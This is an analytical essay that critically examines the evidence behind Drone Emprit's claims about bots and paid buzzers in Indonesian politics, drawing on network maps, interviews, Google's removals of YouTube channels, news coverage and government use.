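Evidence of coordination is weaker when it comes only from the shape of a network map. Arnus, Hasrullah and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Propaganda in The 2024 Presidential Election*, examined Drone Emprit Academic's maps of Twitter conversations around the candidates' debates. They found small groups of accounts that praised Prabowo Subianto or his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, and had no links to the main conversation. Within these groups, many accounts retweeted many others. They treated this pattern as characteristic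 of bots and concluded that the Prabowo–Gibran ticket used bots.

One of the groups had ten accounts, each retweeted by another member. Ten volunteers who agree to retweet each other can easily form every possible link among themselves, as can ten programs. Fans and local party branches are especially likely to form such groups, because they often share posters and slogans with each other without arguing with opponents. The groups may also look more isolated than they are, because the map leaves out their members' posts on other topics.

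Arnus and colleagues also describe a group supporting the rival vice-presidential candidate Muhaimin Iskandar as a probable bot network, although it centred on a single account instead of forming a mesh. On another map, they suggest that points with no connection to the main network may be bots. If a mesh, a star and scattered points all count as evidence, almost any account outside the main conversation could be labelled a bot.

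To test the claim, a researcher could score each account, check whether the accounts post at all hours or repeat each other's text, and apply the same checks to known volunteer groups from all three campaigns. If the volunteers formed equally dense groups, density would not distinguish bots from volunteers. Botometer's archive would help little because it ends before the study's period, October 2023 to February 2024, and so excludes accounts opened for the campaign.

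Even firm proof of automation would not support the study's conclusion about the ticket, because people outside a candidate's staff may also order a bot network. They could include a donor, a business hoping for favours or an enthusiastic supporter with some programming skill.

### Asking the buzzers

The most direct outside evidence about who runs these accounts comes from interviews. In late 2021, *The threat of cyber troops*, by Sastramidjaja, Berenschot and colleagues, introduced the results of a research project on five controversies, including the 2019 elections, the Omnibus Law and a leadership struggle in the Democratic Party. The researchers read the online material closely, mapped the conversations with Drone Emprit's software, and then traced and interviewed 78 buzzers and influencers.

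The interviews showed informal, changing networks of freelancers, unlike the click farms and large marketing companies that do this work in some other countries. Coordinators planned campaigns, buzzers ran fake accounts, and well-known influencers took money to join in. Only some of the posting was automated, so a bot test alone would have missed part of these operations, probably including the influencers, who post under their own names.

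Coordinators also gave the researchers indications that senior politicians, people in or around the cabinet, and wealthy businessmen had funded the work. Such testimony can provide evidence about funding that a map cannot, but it can also be wrong, since a coordinator may guess at the source of the money or exaggerate a client's importance.

The project supports Drone Emprit's general picture of organised campaigns, but it wasn't a fully independent check, because Fahmi co-wrote the introduction with three other people and his company was a partner. Its interviews with 78 people who did work as buzzers or influencers also can't show how often the maps put innocent users under suspicion. Measuring that would require researchers to choose suspicious accounts at random, contact their owners and count the mistakes.

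Police can sometimes learn more about the payments, though not always who made them. *Sindikat Buzzer Penyebaran Hoaks Dibongkar Polisi, Delapan Orang Jadi Tersangka* (Anugrahadi, 2026) reports that Jakarta police named eight suspects in an alleged hoax syndicate in July 2026, with roles ranging from making content to boosting it with comments. A second report, *Bayaran Sindikat Buzzer Hoaks Terkuak, Sosok Pemesan Utama Diburu Polisi* (Anugrahadi, 2026), adds that the group had been active since 2024, that its fees depended on the issue and the difficulty of the content, and that police were still looking for the main client.

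### Google's removals in 2026

Google provides a check from inside a platform through its quarterly bulletin on the "coordinated influence operations" it has stopped. For July to September 2026, it listed 19,372 Indonesia-linked YouTube channels that supported the Indonesian government: 6,888 in July, 10,134 in August and 2,350 in September. The August network also criticised the government's critics. Republika's *Google Ungkap Operasi Buzzer Pro-Pemerintah RI yang Terbesar di Dunia* (2026) compares the 19,372 channels with 14,472 in a network linked to China.

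Some reports give the Indonesian total as 19,389. Almira (2026) explains the difference in *19.896 Kanal YouTube Pro Pemerintah Ditutup, Komdigi Minta Penjelasan Google*. In July, Google also removed 17 channels that supported the government in several languages, and the bulletin lists no country of origin for them. The 19,896 in Almira's headline matches neither total.

Fahmi counted 27,516 Indonesia-linked channels in Google's reports of removals over the five years to September 2026, with 99% removed after September 2025. He told Baharudin and Tehusijarana that the scale suggested mass production rather than supporters acting on their own. This inference is reasonable because thousands of unconnected fans would be unlikely to end up in one Google investigation. But better detection can also increase removals. When Reuters asked about the increase, Google replied only that it routinely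 disrupts such operations, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia asks Google to clarify removal of 19,000 YouTube channels, ministry says* (2026).

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists the removal in April and May 2026 of 123 channels that supported the Indonesian government and 235 that criticised it. Of the critical channels, 78 also promoted a particular official and party. These numbers are much smaller than the following quarter's, but they are some evidence that Google doesn't search for one side only.

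Indonesia's digital ministry asked Google for its methods, review process, examples and error rates. Almira reports that Google cited YouTube's spam policy as the basis for the removals. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell how many genuine channels Google removed by mistake. Drone Emprit's bot scores also lack error rates. Google did not identify who ran or financed the channels, or establish any connection with known buzzer networks.

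### What platforms can see

Unlike outside analysts, a platform can check which devices and internet addresses an account uses, which phone number or email address its owner registered, and whether someone opened hundreds of accounts in one session. A platform can easily connect fifty channels that have different names but share a phone. Drone Emprit has access only to the channels' public activity, so it could miss the connection if the operators varied the text and timing. Google has not said which of these signals it used in the Indonesian cases.

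Google may also hold payment records. In April 2024 it closed one account used to buy advertisements and another used to earn money from them, both part of an Indonesia-linked campaign supporting the ruling party, according to Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2024). Billing details could lead to a customer, although that customer may be an intermediary. Outside analysts, however, can follow a message from TikTok to X to the news sites, while each company sees mainly its own services.

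Nobody appears to have measured how far Google's findings and Drone Emprit's overlap. Google's bulletins give totals and short descriptions but don't list the removed channels. With a list, a researcher could calculate what share of those channels Drone Emprit had flagged, and what share of Drone Emprit's flagged channels were later removed by Google. Google sometimes credits outsiders, such as Meta or the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, for a lead, but it credits no one in the Indonesian entries for April and May 2026.

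Such a list would also help check Drone Emprit's sentiment figures. Fadhliansyah reported Drone Emprit's analysis of the Gibran petition, which included YouTube and began on 10 September. Google removed 2,350 pro-government channels that month, and some of them may have contributed to Drone Emprit's counts, depending on when it collected the videos.

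## How the findings are published, reported and used by government

Fahmi usually publishes Drone Emprit's findings in a series of posts on X. He has also put analyses on SlideShare, a presentation-sharing site. A typical analysis has a line graph of the number of posts counted over time, a map labelling the main groups and accounts, and a short explanation of what Fahmi thinks happened.

Inside Indonesia reported in 2021 that Fahmi shared his findings "instantly" with more than 104,000 Twitter followers. The software makes this speed possible. Liendya's 2023 thesis on its use in a newsroom, *Penerapan Konsep Social Network Analysis*, cites the company's statement that users can get initial findings on a new topic in under ten minutes. To check those findings by labelling 500 posts by hand, one person would need about two hours at 15 seconds per post, so an analysis published within an hour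 of an event is unlikely to include such a check.

In September 2019, student protests spread under the hashtag #GejayanMemanggil, named after a street in Yogyakarta. Fahmi wrote that #TurunkanJokowi ("bring down Jokowi", the president at the time) began to trend only a day after the students' hashtag took off. Legowo writes in *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru*, a 2023 study of Drone Emprit and its Twitter audience, that Fahmi worked from the dates of tweets, usernames, follower counts, retweets, likes and profile photos.

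Other researchers can check the order in which two hashtags trended, but the reason for that order is harder to establish. Outsiders may have hijacked the protest, or the students may have become angrier. Legowo treats #TurunkanJokowi as disinformation that Drone Emprit had identified, but a demand for a president's removal can't be true or false. To justify the label, an analyst would have to show that fake accounts pushed the hashtag or that people used it to spread false stories. Legowo also searched Twitter in May 2022 and found the hashtag in a tweet from March 2018, so the slogan was much older than the trend.

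### The 2016 demonstration and Fahmi's principles

Fahmi became widely known in 2016 for his work on false reports of deaths at a demonstration in Jakarta. Large crowds were protesting against Basuki, the city's Christian governor, over a remark they considered blasphemous. Lim (2017) describes the rally on 2 December as possibly the largest demonstration in Indonesia's history.

Social network analysis is useful for a rumour like this because it can trace who repeated the claim, when, and in which groups. Hospitals, police and families are still needed to confirm whether anyone died. The analysis may also miss where the rumour started, because the earliest public post may be a copy of a private WhatsApp message.

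OODA Loop's *In Indonesia, Fake News is Ubiquitous* (2019) reported that by December 2019 Fahmi was the first expert news outlets turned to when an issue dominated social media. He sometimes names individuals, as in Rest of World's *“Fake news” laws are failing to stem Covid-19 misinformation in Southeast Asia* (2021), where he identified the musician Jerinx and a former health minister as Indonesia's two most influential spreaders of health misinformation.

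Fahmi reportedly says that he sides with the data and doesn't claim to be neutral. This commits him to publishing a result whichever camp it helps. It offers less guidance on decisions he makes before he has data, such as which controversy to study and which keywords to use.

At the 2021 seminar where he called buzzing a profession, Fahmi described "cyber troops" as online communities controlled by governments, the military, political parties and major industries, each with its own influencers, buzzers and teams of fans, according to Tempo. He wanted the public to know when buzzers were attacking them. An analyst with this aim can still do careful work, but readers have good reason to ask what evidence would persuade him that a campaign was spontaneous.

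### Antaranews.com's editorial meetings

Antaranews.com, the website of Indonesia's state news agency, began experimenting with Drone Emprit in 2018. Liendya's account of what followed relies entirely on in-depth interviews, so it describes the work as people at the site explained it. Liendya recommends that future researchers observe the newsroom directly.

The managing editor and the heads of the news desks meet daily. The team responsible for Drone Emprit presents its analysis, and the desk heads present their plans. They choose the main stories and decide who will cover them, in what format and by when. They estimate how many people will read each story. Drone Emprit supplies a dashboard and a map of social media conversations, which help the desk heads find topics and angles that interest readers. The map ranks influential accounts by degree.

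Liendya calls this "reversed agenda-setting", in which online discussion influences what the news media cover, rather than the media influencing which issues the public considers important. Liendya found that Antaranews.com worked this way only on certain topics, such as the 2019 presidential debates and corrections of election hoaxes. For natural disasters and other public problems, editors sent reporters to the scene and relied on their own news judgement. They also sought credible sources for stories that began on social media and did not let Drone Emprit's analysis alone determine their coverage.

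These precautions matter because buzzers can manufacture a trend. If 200 accounts push a slogan until it appears on an editor's dashboard, a news story about it can bring the campaign a much larger audience.

In *Cyber mercenaries vs the KPK*, Wijayanto and Maizar published a Drone Emprit map of online news coverage from an earlier campaign, which alleged that the Corruption Eradication Commission was a "Taliban hotbed". They argue that by covering the allegation, mainstream media amplified cyber troops who were building support for the 2019 revision of the commission's law, which seriously weakened the commission. Editors can therefore use Drone Emprit both to find a popular topic and to investigate who made it popular, although a tight deadline favours the first use.

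Tempo magazine used Drone Emprit to save time, even though its parent company had its own data unit, according to a 2020 thesis by Wardani that Liendya summarises. VICE's *‘This Is Pure Business. It Has Nothing to Do With Personal Politics’* combined a Drone Emprit analysis with an interview with Ibang, a campaign operator who supervised a team of 20. Ibang explained how the work was done, and the analysis supported the point that anonymous accounts with few followers can produce viral content. This combination is stronger than a map alone because the operator could describe intentions, which maps don't show.

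### Percentages as news

The news site IDN Times has published several stories mainly about Drone Emprit's figures. Ariesta's article on the wiretapping case appeared on 12 November 2026, two days after the end of the period it covered, and drew on a thread Drone Emprit had posted on X. Besides percentages, the thread gave Drone Emprit's interpretation of the debate, which was that people had moved on from the alleged bugging to power relations within law enforcement, and that some now suspected other agencies with wiretapping powers. The article presents much of this as the view of "the public", although it comes from the people who posted.

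Headlines can make such results sound more decisive than they are. The headline of Nafian's article on the later analysis of the same case states that netizens responded negatively, but the article's summary describes negative sentiment as only slightly dominant.

Fadhliansyah reported that conversation about the lawsuit over Vice-President Gibran had grown more than 800-fold, but the baseline was a period before anyone had filed the suit. The early daily counts in the same article, which ranged from about 400 to 1,100, are a more useful baseline. The peak on the day of the ruling was between 8 and 23 times those counts.

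All three articles give the period, the platforms and the number of items. Nafian also lists keywords but not the rules for combining them, and Ariesta and Fadhliansyah apparently don't give the query at all. None appears to include an error rate for the sentiment labels or to state whether a client requested the analysis. The articles could add the query and the client in two sentences, but Drone Emprit would have to measure the error rate before they could report it.

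### How a suspicion became "proven" in the #STYstay case

On 6 January 2025, Indonesia's football association dismissed the national team's South Korean coach, Shin Tae-yong. Supporters protested under the hashtag #STYstay. On 30 January, Drone Emprit analyst Slovenia Istiani presented an analysis of the online conversation at a discussion in Jakarta. Budi Setiawan, founder of the Football Institute, defended the dismissal at the same event.

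Istiani said that both ordinary users and bots had posted #STYstay, and that Drone Emprit suspected the bots were organised. The bots behaved alike on Twitter and Instagram, retweeting or commenting to raise engagement without adding information, and usually didn't discuss football. Budi went further, saying that the research "proves" buzzers were used to promote the hashtag and that its results matched the Football Institute's findings of interests outside football. VOI published these statements under the headline *Allegations Of Shin Tae-yong Using Buzzer Proven In Emprit Drone Research* (2025), which attributes the use of buzzers to the coach himself.

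Each version of the claim needs more evidence than the one before:

| Source of the claim | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Istiani | Drone Emprit suspects that organised bots promoted #STYstay | Similar text, timing or behaviour across the accounts |
| Budi | The research proves that #STYstay used buzzers | Proof that people ran the accounts to promote a message |
| VOI's headline | Shin used buzzers | Proof that Shin ordered, paid for or knowingly used them |

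Istiani's evidence fits the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because fans who rarely discuss football may still retweet in support of a coach they like, and none of the evidence concerns Shin's own conduct. VOI reports totals of 6,090 articles and 14,478 social media mentions, but doesn't say how many of the mentions came from the suspected accounts. Without that number, readers can't tell whether those accounts were a minor part of a genuine protest or created much of its apparent size. VOI also doesn't report the query, the error rate or who paid for the research.

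Istiani interpreted the opposing hashtag, #STYout, more gently, attributing it to ordinary people dissatisfied with Shin who amplified a statement by Erick Thohir, the head of the football association. But repeating the same message was one reason for suspecting the accounts behind #STYstay. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to both hashtags and publish the number of suspicious accounts in each.

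### Government use

In the earliest reported case, in 2016, the communications ministry is said to have asked Fahmi to trace a false story about Chinese workers. A website was then blocked. The timing suggests that his analysis contributed to the decision, but the ministry appears not to have explained publicly how much it mattered. A trace finds the earliest copy in the available data, which may be on a site that copied the story from elsewhere. A mistake in such a case is more serious than a wrong percentage in a news story.

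The ministry also reportedly adopted Fahmi's technology to filter online content. In 2019, then-minister Rudiantara credited the ministry's own "AIS Team", a cyber patrol, with finding 353 hoaxes that February, according to Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat. The team could have used Fahmi's software, so this official account neither confirms nor disproves the report.

Ministries are reportedly among Media Kernels Indonesia's paying clients too, but there seems to be no public list of which ones or what they receive. A ministry might buy a weekly count of complaints about a public service, or a list of the accounts that criticise a minister most effectively. Contracts or tender documents would show what each ministry bought.

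The best-documented user of Drone Emprit within the state is Antaranews.com, which belongs to the government but uses the system for journalism. There appears to be no public record of any ministry using it in 2025 or 2026. Academic studies of government decisions, such as those by Nuzila and by Sumartias and colleagues, aren't evidence that officials commissioned the analyses or acted on them.

### When clients may also be subjects

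Fahmi has accused governments, parties and large industries of controlling cyber troops. They are also likely customers for social media monitoring, and a company that sells to them may have to decide whether to publish a map that embarrasses a client. It could protect the client without falsifying anything by choosing another topic, waiting until the controversy had passed or giving a cluster a more favourable name.

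Competitors reportedly regard Drone Emprit's maps as distinctive but say people still have to find the patterns in them. This makes the conflict of interest more troubling, because commercial pressure can influence a person's interpretation more easily than it can alter a count of retweets.

Private analyses could do more harm, because an official could use a map of a policy's most effective critics to decide whom to silence. Liendya describes a start-up, Astramaya, which uses the Media Kernels software and offers "stakeholder mapping" to monitor a client's "promoters" and "destructors". Such a map could help a company answer complaints or help a security agency choose targets.

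That possibility is a realistic concern in Indonesia. In 2021, Inside Indonesia, citing the digital rights group SAFENet, reported that the government's cybersecurity measures had targeted government critics and spared pro-government cyber troops. Amnesty International's *Military silences dissent with disinformation campaigns branding activists and journalists ‘foreign agents’* (2026) describes campaigns by dozens of accounts that presented themselves as part of the military and hundreds of anonymous accounts. One target was Andrie Yunus, an activist with the human rights group KontraS. Coordinated videos accused him of staging an acid attack on himself, although state investigations led to the arrest of four military officers. There appears to be no evidence that Drone Emprit had any part in these campaigns.

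Fahmi's defenders can point to his published findings. His maps showed overwhelming rejection of the Omnibus Law on Twitter while the government was promoting it, and he traced a hashtag against student protesters to anonymous and bot-like accounts. He reportedly lost a client over a finding he made public. Drone Emprit Academic gave outside researchers free access, so they could study subjects that a paying client might have preferred to avoid. The Rest of World profile *How one coder became Indonesia's misinformation guru* concluded that most observers thought Fahmi "successfully treads the line" between possible clients and possible targets (quoted in Werdmuller, 2021, under the same title).

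If the report is accurate, the lost client is the most persuasive part of this defence, because publishing that finding cost Fahmi money. Free access has been a weaker argument since Twitter restricted its data in 2023.

Readers also can't tell from a company's published critical analyses what it left out. Suppose it studied 20 controversies, half of them embarrassing to clients, and published all ten of the harmless analyses but only six of the embarrassing ones. Readers would see six analyses that suggested independence and wouldn't know about the other four. A note on each analysis stating who paid for it, and whether any client had a stake in the topic, would help readers judge the published ones.

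Such a note would not protect the people on a confidential map. Protecting them would require a rule about what clients may receive, and Media Kernels Indonesia does not appear to have published one about giving clients the names of individual critics.
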